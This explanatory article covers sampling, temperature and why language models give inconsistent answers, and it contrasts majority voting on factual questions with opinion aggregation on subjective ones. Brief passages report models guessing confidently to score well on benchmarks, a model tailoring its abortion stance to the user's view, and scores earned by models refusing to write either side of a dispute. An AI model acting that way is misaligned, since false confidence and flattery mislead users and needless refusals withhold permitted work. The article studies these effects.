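# Combining a language model's inconsistent answers: majority voting for factual questions, opinion aggregation for subjective ones

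## Sampling a language model, and the two kinds of question

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer requests. If you ask one of them the same question in ten separate conversations, its answers may disagree, partly because the writing it was trained on contains errors and disagreements.

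There are two broad ways to turn several answers into one result. Counting the answers and keeping the most frequent makes sense when the question has a single correct answer. When informed people reasonably disagree, it makes sense to combine the differing answers into one that represents them all fairly. In practice, users need to know when to count answers, what to do when counting is unsuitable, and how to check the result of either method.

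### How a model produces an answer

A model builds its reply from tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, gives a simplified example of a customer-service program with only four possible next tokens, each standing for an action. Scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become probabilities of 63.7% for looking up the order, 20.2% for escalating the case, 14.2% for asking the customer to clarify and 1.9% for denying the request.

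The computer then picks one token. It can always take the most likely one, but the common alternative is to draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. To do this, it generates a number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.637 selects the order lookup, one from there to 0.839 the escalation, one from there to 0.981 the request to clarify, and anything higher the denial. The computer adds the chosen token to the text, the model computes new probabilities for the next token, and the process repeats until the reply ends. One unlikely draw near the start can therefore change the rest of the reply. A *sample* is one complete answer produced this way.

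Samples vary more when the probability is spread more evenly across tokens. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Roitman (2026) contrasts "2 + 2 =", where the next token is "4" with about 99% probability, with "I enjoy eating", where many foods are plausible. Repeated sampling will nearly always give "4" for the first but will produce a variety of foods for the second.

### Temperature

*Temperature* is a setting that makes sampling more varied when it is high and more predictable when it is low. It acts on the next-token probabilities just before the draw. The rule is to raise each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and then rescale so that the results add up to one again. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, write it in essentially this form, with p(i) for the model's own probability of token i:

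$$p_T(i) = \frac{p(i)^{1/T}}{\sum_j p(j)^{1/T}}$$

At T = 1 nothing changes. Below 1 the likeliest token gains at the expense of the rest, and as T approaches 0 it takes everything. Above 1 the probabilities drift towards equality. (Hydari and Iqbal divide the scores by T before applying the softmax, which comes to the same thing.)

Take T = 0.5 in the customer-service example. The power 1/T is then 2, so the rule squares each probability: 0.637 becomes 0.406, 0.202 becomes 0.041, and so on. The four squares add up to 0.467, and 0.406 divided by 0.467 is 0.869. Hydari and Iqbal give the figures for three temperatures:

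| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask to clarify | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) gives a procedure that helps explain the exponent. To sample at a temperature of 1/2, it draws twice at the ordinary setting and keeps the result only if the two draws match. Otherwise it discards both and starts again. A temperature of 1/3 requires three matching draws. Two draws are both order lookups about 41% of the time and both denials about once in 2,800 tries, so denials almost never appear in the results.

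Users cannot always set the temperature. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5 models*, quotes an error message stating that one GPT-5 model supports only the default value of 1. The documentation of LiteLLM, a tool for sending requests to many companies' models, lists a similar restriction for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Users of such models cannot apply rules of thumb such as Roitman's (0.7 for factual tasks, 1.0 to 1.2 for creative writing, 0 for code and mathematics) and have to sample at the default temperature if they want several answers.

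A temperature of 0, where users can set it, doesn't guarantee identical answers either. As Hydari and Iqbal explain, a company's servers process many users' requests together in batches, and a change in the batch can slightly alter the rounding in the arithmetic. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may differ.

### From samples to an answer distribution

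Samples with different wording count as the same answer if their final answers match, as in "It opened in 1932" and "The year was 1932". The *answer distribution* is the share of samples that each distinct answer would receive if the model answered the question very many times. The *most common answer* is the one with the largest share, whether or not it is correct.

Nobody can work out these shares by listing every possible reply. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10<sup>93</sup> sequences of just twenty tokens. Repeated sampling can estimate the shares instead. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) justifies this with the law of large numbers, by which the fraction of independent samples with a given answer converges to the model's probability of producing that answer as the samples accumulate.

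Ten samples give only a rough estimate of the answer distribution, though. If the true split were exactly 50–50, ten draws would still come out 7 to 3 or more lopsided about a third of the time. With a thousand draws, a split that lopsided would practically never happen.

Temperature also changes the distribution of whole answers, but not by the formula above, which applies to single tokens. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that applying the formula to each token gives a different distribution from applying it to whole answers. *Power-SMC* (2026) attributes the difference to rescaling, which temperature sampling does at every token, whereas applying the formula to whole answers would rescale once, over all possible answers.

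The gap can change which answer is most common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone asks which day a shop closes. At T = 1, 60% of replies begin with "On" and continue with Monday or Tuesday, each equally likely, while 40% begin with "Every" and always continue with Sunday. Sunday is therefore the most common answer, with 40% against 30% each for Monday and Tuesday. At T = 0.5, the share of replies beginning with "On" rises to 69%, so Monday and Tuesday get nearly 35% each and Sunday falls to 31%. If the formula had applied to whole answers, Sunday would have risen to 47%. Changing the model, prompt or temperature can therefore change the most common answer.

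### The bridge and the voting age

Here are two questions with ten invented samples each.

| Question | Ten samples |
|---|---|
| In what year did the town's bridge open? | 1932, 1932, 1934, 1932, 1932, 1934, 1932, 1932, 1934, 1932 |
| Should the voting age be 16? | No, Yes, No, No, No, No, Yes, No, Yes, No |

Both sets of answers split 7 to 3. The year the bridge opened is a *factual question*, meaning that it has one correct answer, which does not depend on who answers. A bridge opens once, so at least three of the ten samples must be wrong, and if the true year is 1934, seven are. If "open" could mean either the ceremony or the first traffic, two years might be defensible, and such hard cases need separate treatment. Without further evidence, the three samples for 1934 are probably wrong, and dropping them loses little information.

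The voting age is a *subjective question*, one on which informed people can reasonably differ because their values, tastes or experience differ. Someone who stresses that sixteen-year-olds can work and pay tax may favour the change, while someone who gives more weight to maturity of judgement may oppose it, and both may have their facts right. The three samples in favour might be noise, since a model can make mistakes on subjective questions too. But they might also reflect a view that many people hold for good reasons, in which case answering only "No" misrepresents the state of opinion, even if more people oppose the change than support it.

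For the bridge question, the natural tool is a *majority vote*, which returns the answer that the most samples gave, here 1932. Strictly, this is a plurality vote, because the winning answer needs more samples than any other answer but may have fewer than half of them. Roitman gives the usual reason for trusting it, that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer while mistakes tend to lead to different answers.

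Taking more samples makes a majority vote more likely to return the model's most common answer. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) includes a proof that, with independent samples and no tie for first place, the probability of this approaches 1 as the number of samples grows. The guarantee is stronger when the *margin*, the difference in share between the most common answer and the runner-up, is wide. More samples don't establish whether 1932 is the right year, however. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, point out that when a model's most common answer is wrong, extra samples only make the vote more likely to return that wrong answer.

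For the voting age, the counterpart is *opinion aggregation*, which combines several differing views into one output. The output might be a statement both sides could accept, for instance that sixteen-year-olds deserve more say in decisions that affect them and that any change in the voting age should come with better civic education. It might also be a list of the main positions with the reasons for each, or a breakdown of how much support each has. Even a compromise figure can make sense, since somebody might propose a voting age of 17. A compromise makes no sense for the bridge, because the average of its ten samples is 1932.6, which matches none of them.

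The two results also need different checks. We can verify when the bridge opened from the town's records. Since no record establishes what the voting age should be, we have to test a combined opinion by asking whether the people who hold each view would find their view fairly represented.

### Why the samples are not a poll

The level of agreement among samples doesn't show whether a question is factual or subjective, because language models can agree strongly even when no answer is correct. *The One-Word Census* (2026) collected one-word picks from 105 language models in 96 categories where no pick is correct. In the median category, the top answer took 58% of the picks. "Hammer" took 95% in its category and "Sahara" 99%, while the favourite virtue, honesty, got 23%.

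The models' favourite words had an average share of 63%, compared with the 12% expected if the same words were drawn in proportion to their frequency in ordinary writing. Word frequency alone therefore does not explain the models' answers. A question with no correct answer can still produce a lopsided count.

The 30% of voting-age samples in favour is also an unreliable estimate of how many people would be in favour. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model answered 20 survey questions from the OpinionQA collection under five personas, which are instructions to answer as a particular sort of person. The model answered each question 50 times per persona. All 50 answers were identical in 57 of the 100 question-persona pairs, and the most common answer made up more than 90% of the runs in 80 of them.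 Real people who fit the same short description would probably disagree far more.

Giving the model a target distribution did not fix this. In a separate test at temperature 1, the model still produced a single answer in over 94% of runs for every target that spread the probability over more than one answer. This is only one experimental set-up, and other models or prompts may do better, but it is reason enough to estimate how many people want votes at sixteen by asking people, rather than by counting the share of "Yes" among a chatbot's samples.

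## Why pretraining leaves a model with several answers

*Pretraining* is the first stage of building a language model. It adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the model gives a higher probability to each token that actually comes next in an enormous body of text. Nothing in the procedure labels a statement as true or false. If the text contains two dates for the opening of a bridge, the trained model gives some probability to both.

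Training text leaves a model with several answers partly because the people who wrote it disagree. The model may also produce a different plausible answer each time it is asked about a fact that the text hardly mentions. Lowering the temperature can hide both problems, but the drawbacks depend on whether the question is factual or subjective.

### When authors disagree

Suppose that 70 of 100 authors write that a bridge opened in 1932 and 30 write that it opened in 1934. A model scores best on the usual training objective when its probabilities match these shares, so in the ideal case it would answer "1932" in about 70% of samples at temperature 1. This is difficult to check on real text because nobody knows what each author on the web believes. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, avoided this problem by using invented authors.

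Their simulated authors wrote in an artificial language with 200 names and two relations. One can read its sentences as height comparisons among 200 tennis players, such as "player 2 is taller than player 1." Each author ranked some of the players and had no opinion about the rest. Every author was consistent, because a ranking cannot contradict itself. A program then turned each ranking into short texts containing only comparisons the author accepted, often as small arguments such as "player 2 is taller than player 1, player 9 is shorter than player 1, so player 2 is taller than player 9."

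Betz and Richardson created 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors. They varied how much of the ranking all members shared, and in half of the societies authors could compare only players who stood fairly close together in their ranking. Each society's authors contributed equally to its 101,000 texts. The researchers trained a separate small model from scratch on each society's texts alone. They then hid the relation in a sentence such as "player 2 is ___ than player 3" and recorded the probability the model gave to "taller".

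They compared this probability with the *vote ratio*, the average of the authors' votes on the sentence:

$$\mathrm{VR}(s)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i(s)$$

Here n is the number of authors, and v is 1 for an author who accepts sentence s, 0 for one who accepts its opposite, and 0.5 for one with no view. If three of five authors accept "taller", one accepts "shorter" and one has no view, the vote ratio is 3.5 divided by 5, or 0.7.

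The models' probabilities were close to the vote ratios on sentences about which most authors had a view. The gap was larger where many authors had no view, especially in small societies. Most models were also overconfident, meaning their probabilities were generally closer to 0 or 1 than the vote ratios were. The exceptions were models trained on large societies with strong disagreement. When authors were split, the model's probabilities were therefore split too, though often more lopsidedly.

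### Contradictions from consistent authors

Counting votes sentence by sentence has an odd consequence that voting theorists call the *discursive dilemma*. Suppose three authors write about the bridge, and let p be "the bridge opened in 1932" and q be "the bridge carried trams from its first day".

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Author B | Yes | No | No |
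| Author C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (2 to 1) | Yes (2 to 1) | No (2 to 1) |

Each author is consistent, but most accept p, most accept q, and most reject "p and q", so the majority positions contradict each other. This can happen only when at least three statements can't all be true together but any two of them can, as with p, q and the denial of "p and q".

A model that matched the vote ratios perfectly would give p a probability of 67%, q 67% and "p and q" 33%. These probabilities are consistent because they describe the three authors. But if somebody asks the three questions separately and keeps the most common answer to each, the result is yes to p, yes to q and no to "p and q", which is a contradiction. Majority voting can therefore return a set of answers that no author would have given, even when each answer matches what most authors wrote.

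The same can happen with comparisons of height. Suppose one author ranks three players 1, 2, 3 from tallest to shortest, another ranks them 2, 3, 1, and a third ranks them 3, 1, 2. Then two of the three authors put player 1 above player 2, two put 2 above 3, and two put 3 above 1. Betz and Richardson tested their models for such circles by taking three comparisons that could not all be true and counting a violation whenever the two lowest probabilities added up to more than 1. In the example all three probabilities are 2/3, so the sum of the two lowest exceeds the limit by 1/3. This test is stricter than probability theory, which allows a model to assign 2/3 to all three comparisons, but it suits a user who treats any comparison with a probability above 50% as the model's answer.

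Some models failed in up to one in five cases. Models tended to have more violations when their society's vote ratios also had more, with a correlation of 0.54. Betz and Richardson saw no other explanation for the contradictions, so they conclude that vote counting caused them. But that correlation leaves about 70% of the variation between models unexplained, so imperfect learning may also have contributed.

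Their remedy draws on *reflective equilibrium*, the idea, from the philosophers Nelson Goodman and John Rawls, that people justify their beliefs by adjusting them until they fit together. In each of 600 rounds, a program prompted the model with 200 sentences that the model rated as probable, and the model wrote continuations. The program kept the highest-scoring continuations, hid the relations in them and trained the model to fill them in. It used no outside facts or logic checker.

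This reduced the contradictions sharply. In one group of societies, with 15 authors who disagreed strongly and could express only some of their comparisons, violations fell from roughly 15% to under 4%. Further training on the authors' original texts brought no comparable gain. The explanation seems to be that the continuations mostly followed valid arguments and so sometimes reached a conclusion to which the model had given a low probability. Training on that conclusion raised its probability and brought it into line with the premises. (Training a model on its own majority answers is a different method, which a later section covers.)

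The repaired answers were more consistent, but the experiment cannot show that they were more accurate, because the invented players had no true heights. Betz and Richardson also left open whether vote counting explains the contradictions of large models, and whether such models could repair themselves in this way. They give an example that looks similar, in which the model XLM-RoBERTa placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris and Paris north of Warsaw. It seems unlikely that many writers disagree about where Paris is, so this contradiction may well have another cause.

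### Facts that appear only once

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. Disagreement among writers is a poor explanation for these different answers, since hardly anyone writes about Kalai's birthday.

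The paper gives a statistical argument that such errors follow from pretraining. Birthdays are arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from patterns in other text. A famous person's birthday appears in many documents, while somebody else's may appear once, in an obituary, or never. A method dating back to Alan Turing uses the facts that appear once to estimate how many are missing. If 20% of the birthday statements in a large sample of text are about people whose birthday appears there only once, then about 20% of the birthday statements in further text of the same kind will be about people whose birthday is missing from the sample.

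For those people, the model has no evidence favouring any one of the 365 possible dates. But pretraining teaches it to imitate text in which writers state birthdays plainly, so it will tend to state a date, which will almost always be wrong. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a model that has only been pretrained to give false answers for at least about 20% of birthdays.

They call the 20% the *singleton rate*: the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the total number of training examples, N. Their theorem says that, with a probability of at least 99%,

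$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; \text{singleton rate} - \frac{2}{W} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

W is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any of the questions, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures *miscalibration*, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the text. With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million examples and no miscalibration, the two middle terms are about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, and the error rate is at least 18%.

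A badly calibrated model can escape the bound. One that replied "I don't know" to every question would make no errors, but it would imitate the training text poorly. The theorem therefore describes what pretraining tends to produce and does not make false answers inevitable in a finished chatbot. It also applies only to how often answers are wrong and does not directly bound how much they vary. Answers are likely to vary when nothing favours one date over another, as with the three birthdays, but a mistake that the training text repeats, such as a popular misconception, may come out the same in every sample. Kalai and colleagues list these copied errors as a separate cause.

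Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link by controlling how often each fact appeared. They trained very simple models on records from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. The models choose each item based only on the one before, so they can start with one film's cast and finish with another film's director. As the share of facts that appeared once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records in the models' output rose from about 0% to about 50%. The share of false records rose less than the share of facts that appeared once, which is compatible with the theorem because miscalibration also rose.

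The researchers then trained four older language models further on invented biographies, and again found fewer false statements when fewer facts appeared only once. Frequency was not the only factor. In one of these models, T5-Small, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times late in training cut false statements by roughly 40%, apparently because the model then kept to material it was confident about. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8 to 10%. These models are tiny by current standards and the biographies were highly regular, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

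### How often a fact appears

The singleton argument concerns facts that appear only once in the training data, but work on real training text shows that reliability keeps improving well beyond the second mention. An early study, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023), counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a quiz question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), rose from 25% on questions with about 10 such documents to above 55% on questions with about 10,000.

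Two further results count against the explanation that models do worse on rare facts simply because those questions are harder. People who could read the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a selection of questions. Accuracy fell substantially on the questions that lost many documents and barely changed on those that lost few, which suggests that the number of relevant documents affected accuracy.

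In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the open model OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts in 12 languages at many points during its training. At the last point tested, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of correct recall was 0.93. Because the scale is logarithmic, going from 10 documents to 100 matters about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

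Frequency less reliably predicts whether the model will answer correctly about any single fact. For each language, Liu and colleagues looked for the document count that best separated the facts the model got right from those it got wrong. In English, a cut-off of 108 documents classified 82% of the facts correctly. In Spanish, the best cut-off classified only 60% correctly, partly because the model often gave correct answers for facts that were rare in Spanish but common in English. This transfer between languages was limited, however, and the model still answered many questions correctly in English but incorrectly in another language.

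None of this directly measures how much repeated samples differ. Kandpal and colleagues, for example, always took the model's most likely next token, so they had only one answer per question to mark right or wrong. Still, a user can reasonably expect a chatbot's answers to vary more when the question is about a small town's bridge than when it is about the Golden Gate Bridge.

### Low temperature as a vote among the authors

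If a model's probabilities reflect how many authors gave each answer, lowering the temperature favours the majority answer. Suppose the two answers in the earlier example, where authors split 70/30, differ in a single token. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, so the majority answer's probability rises from 70% to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%.

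| Temperature | Answer given by 70% of authors | Answer given by 30% of authors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 3% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

A low temperature helps with the bridge question if the 70% are right, because it removes a mistake that would have appeared in three samples out of ten. On the voting age, the same arithmetic removes the view of 30% of the authors. A user who sees ten identical answers at a low temperature cannot tell whether the model's probabilities were split 70/30 or 99/1.

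*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that low-temperature sampling can amount to a majority vote among the people who produced the training data. The proof assumes a set of experts who contribute equally to the data. At temperature 1, a model that imitates them perfectly performs as well as they do on average, so it can't outperform the best expert. Near temperature 0, it picks the option to which the experts collectively give the most probability. These choices can be better than any single expert's if the experts make mistakes in different places.

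The researchers tested this by training small chess models on games from the website Lichess, excluding players above a certain rating. Near temperature 0, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of around 1,500, well above anyone in their training data. Most of the improvement came from a few positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, the estimated chance of winning rose by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that voting removes occasional blunders.

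A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues found that this group's moves varied less, and they suggest that this explains the result. Stronger players may make fewer random mistakes and share more of their weaknesses, and a vote cannot remove a weakness that most voters share.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) state the condition as uncorrelated errors among the experts, and test it on facts. They took the structure of a real database, replaced its entries with fictional names, and created simulated experts who each knew a random 20% of the facts and held independent false beliefs about the rest. A GPT-2 model trained on the writing of 100 such experts answered over 80% of the questions correctly at temperature 0, but its accuracy at temperature 1 stayed close to the experts' 20%.

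When 100 experts are each wrong 80% of the time, about 20 answer a typical question correctly and the other 80 scatter over many wrong answers, so the correct answer usually gets the most votes. If 30 of those 80 shared one misconception, it would win by 30 to 20, and a model sampled at low temperature would repeat it every time. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people often share misconceptions about fields outside their own, so their errors are usually correlated. A later section covers errors common to many samples or models.

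A model can also do better than its sources if people write mostly about what they know. Lawyers will then supply much of the text on law, and the correct answer will be more common in the training data than in the population. Abreu and colleagues found that models could then reach high accuracy even if each expert knew only a small part of the facts. The same mechanism is a reason for caution with opinions, because a model learns from texts, and somebody who writes a thousand posts about the voting age may carry far more weight than somebody who writes none. Even if a model exactly reproduced the share of each opinion in its training text, those shares might not match the public's.

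### Causes other than pretraining

A model's answers also vary for reasons that have little to do with what authors wrote about the question, such as how the question is worded. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) described a scientist in a paragraph that fitted two similar people, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked which person it was. Over 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight configurations of models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In many of the failures, the model answered correctly when asked about the deciding fact on its own, so the information was available but the longer question did not elicit it.

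Hu and colleagues blame strong associations from pretraining. In their example, someone wants to visit a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, presumably because short distances usually go with walking, although the car has to be there. On 500 everyday questions like this, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Google's Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. The evidence is indirect because the researchers observed only the models' answers, not the process behind them. The results give users a reason to rephrase an important question as well as repeat it. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, now includes a similar check in its Decision Index, which measures whether a model's decision stays the same when the tester moves or rewords the options or negates the question.

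Models can also lack a reliable procedure for a task. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time, although the correct answer is 1. A model receives the word as a few tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", rather than eight letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and got it right.

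*Post-training*, the further training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot, changes the answer distribution again. It can remove some copied errors, such as common misconceptions, but it can also break the link between a model's probabilities and the frequencies in its training text. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model's confidence closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and matched it less well afterwards. The share of samples that give an answer is therefore an even less direct guide to what authors wrote after post-training.

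Post-training can encourage guessing too. Most tests of language models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Nine of the ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold in each question and deducting points for wrong answers. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would lose 9 points, so guessing would raise a model's average score only if it had more than a 90% chance of being right.

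Some tests now count wrong guesses against a model. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by Artificial Analysis, allows models to decline to answer and measures both how often they are right and how often they guess wrongly. In the version of its overall index that Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in October, correct answers on this test make up 10% of a model's score and avoiding wrong guesses makes up 5%. The two need separate measures because a model can know a lot and still guess when it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for correct answers, but that rank alone doesn't show how often Astra guesses. Neither measure shows whether a model would repeat the same guess, though the three birthdays suggest that asking again can sometimes reveal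 that an answer was a guess.

Finally, rounding differences can change an answer even at temperature 0, as the first section explained. They arise because the order in which a computer adds numbers can affect the rounded result. In a common number format, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives exactly 0.6. Differences of this size are too small to reverse a 70/30 split, so they matter mainly for questions on which the training text is almost evenly divided.

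## Deciding whether a question has one correct answer

If a model answers 1932 seven times and 1934 three times, the cause could be that authors disagreed about the year, that the model guessed, or that the question had two meanings. Counting the answers can't distinguish these causes, so the first step is to classify the question by reading it. Most questions fall into one of six cases.

| Case | Example | Treatment |
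|---|---|---|
| A settled fact | In what year did the town's bridge open? | Take a majority vote, and check the records if the answer matters |
| A fact the model does not know | When is Adam Kalai's birthday? | Look it up, or answer "I don't know" |
| An ambiguous question | When did the bridge open, if the ceremony and the first traffic fell in different years? | Ask which is meant, or give one answer per reading |
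| A fact on which experts disagree | Did demands for democracy trigger the Arab Spring? | Report the main explanations, the evidence for each and how many specialists accept it |
| A value question | Should the voting age be 16? | Combine the differing views |
| A mixture of fact and value | Should the town ban lorries from the bridge? | Split the question and treat each part separately |

A useful test is to imagine two people who agree on every relevant fact. If they could still reasonably give different answers, as they could on the voting age, the question involves values. Two historians who knew exactly why people joined the Arab Spring protests would probably agree on what set them off, so that question is factual even though nobody has the full evidence. (They might still argue over what counts as a trigger, but that is an ambiguity in the wording.)

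The second case depends on the model, not the question. The question of Kalai's birthday has one correct answer, and a model trained on the right document could give it. Majority voting can therefore be appropriate for a question with one model, while a search is needed for the same question with another.

### Why the spread of samples cannot do the sorting

Agreement among a model's sampled answers may not reliably show whether a question is factual or a matter of opinion. To test what disagreement means, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, prepared 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set had a single correct answer. Another had several, such as a request to name either of the main factions in the English Civil War. The third lacked a detail needed to answer it.

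They put these questions to five models and tested 16 methods of estimating how uncertain a model is. A method scored 1 if it picked out the bad answers perfectly and 0 if it did no better than chance. A simple measure of agreement among samples scored 0.51 on the single-answer questions, 0.39 on those with several correct answers, and 0.36 on a mixture of single-answer and ambiguous questions. The other 15 methods also did worse on the last two sets than on the single-answer questions.

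The two drops have opposite causes. When asked for one desert animal, a model that can name four and is equally likely to give any of them will produce each in about 25% of samples, which looks the same as guessing among four dates. On the ambiguous questions, the models rarely responded with a clarifying question. They tended to answer the same reading each time, so their samples agreed and the question seemed to have one correct answer.

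Answers to plain factual questions can also be unstable. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded factual and mathematical questions without changing their meaning and tested 13 models on them. In the worst cases, a model alternated between right and wrong answers on more than 23% of the questions. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) reports that in medical cases where the decision depends on values, rewording changed fewer than 9% of three leading models' decisions on average, and asking the same question again changed 3%. Together, these results show that a user can't take changing answers as a sign that a question is subjective. They don't show that models are steadier on values than on facts, because the two studies used different models and measures.

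Agreement among a model's answers also doesn't show that a question is factual, as the one-word picks in the first section showed. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) describes six psychology studies in which GPT-3.5 answered some questions almost identically every time, although human participants' answers had varied widely. The researchers called this the "correct answer" effect, though the questions, on subjects such as politics and moral philosophy, had no correct answer. Newer models can be just as consistent. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five families of models gave the same verdict after rewording on at least nine of the ten moral scenarios tested, though this is a small sample.

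Variation among a model's answers may still be a weak hint about whether a question has one correct answer. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each question five times at a temperature of 0.2. Both models were highly consistent on mathematics, but their answers varied on more than half of the questions about which emoji goes with a tweet. Such variation is a reason to reread the question, which may be subjective, ambiguous or merely hard.

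### Measuring consistency on value questions

An influential early attempt to measure this steadiness came from Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* They used about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics and defined four kinds of consistency. For a question such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable, these are:

- *paraphrase consistency*: the same answer to different wordings of the question
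- *topic consistency*: similar answers to related questions, such as whether the law should allow euthanasia
- *use-case consistency*: the same position in a multiple-choice answer and a free-form reply
- *multilingual consistency*: the same answer in English, Chinese, German and Japanese.

The scale runs from 0, for no change, to about 0.46, for a complete reversal between two options. It compares the probabilities the model gives each option, so a fall in the top option's probability from 90% to 60% counts as some inconsistency even though the most common answer stays the same. Topic consistency is the loosest of the four, since someone can think euthanasia is morally wrong and still want it to be legal.

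Large models were fairly consistent on all four measures. The researchers also tested 165 people on two of the measures, paraphrase and topic, and the models were at least as consistent as the people. The models were less consistent on controversial topics than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving, but this difference is hard to use for sorting questions because its size depended on the model. Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent across related questions when the topic was uncontroversial, while GPT-4o was only about 17% more consistent. Consistency also varied widely among the controversial topics. Llama 3's inconsistency score was about 0.4 on euthanasia, close to a complete reversal, and 0 on women's rights.

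*VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) is a harder test. The researchers collected about 115,000 disputes from Wikipedia and had a language model draft two prompts for each, one asking the model under test to explain why it holds a view and the other asking why it holds the opposite view. One pair concerns whether sweatshops harm workers or help poor countries to develop. Another model rated how far the two replies agreed, and the researchers converted the ratings to a score from 0 to 100. A model scored 100 on a pair if it refused both requests and 50 if it refused one.

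Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68, GPT-4o 25 and the chat version of GPT-5 only 19. Claude Haiku 3.5 scored highest, at 69, but about 30 of those points came from pairs in which it refused at least one request, compared with about 7 points for Sonnet 4. A high score can therefore reflect refusals as well as a settled position. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that a model can score well while favouring values that many people consider undesirable.

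A low score is hard to interpret too, because the prompts specify what the model should argue. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compares neutral and one-sided requests on 107 issues from Sweden's 2026 election. Given neutral requests, GPT usually produced balanced text on 77 of the issues. When asked to support a proposition, the six models studied complied 83% to 93% of the time on average. A model can evidently have a stable default and still write for either side on request.

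A model can also give one user consistent answers but answer other users differently. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. In most of them, the user revealed a randomly assigned position before asking about the topic. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 moved towards the user's view, while Google's Gemma 4 refused to take a position with anyone. If somebody mentions their politics and then asks the same question ten times, the answers may agree because the model adapted them all to that person. It is safer to draw each sample in a fresh conversation that contains only the question.

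### Two readings or two views

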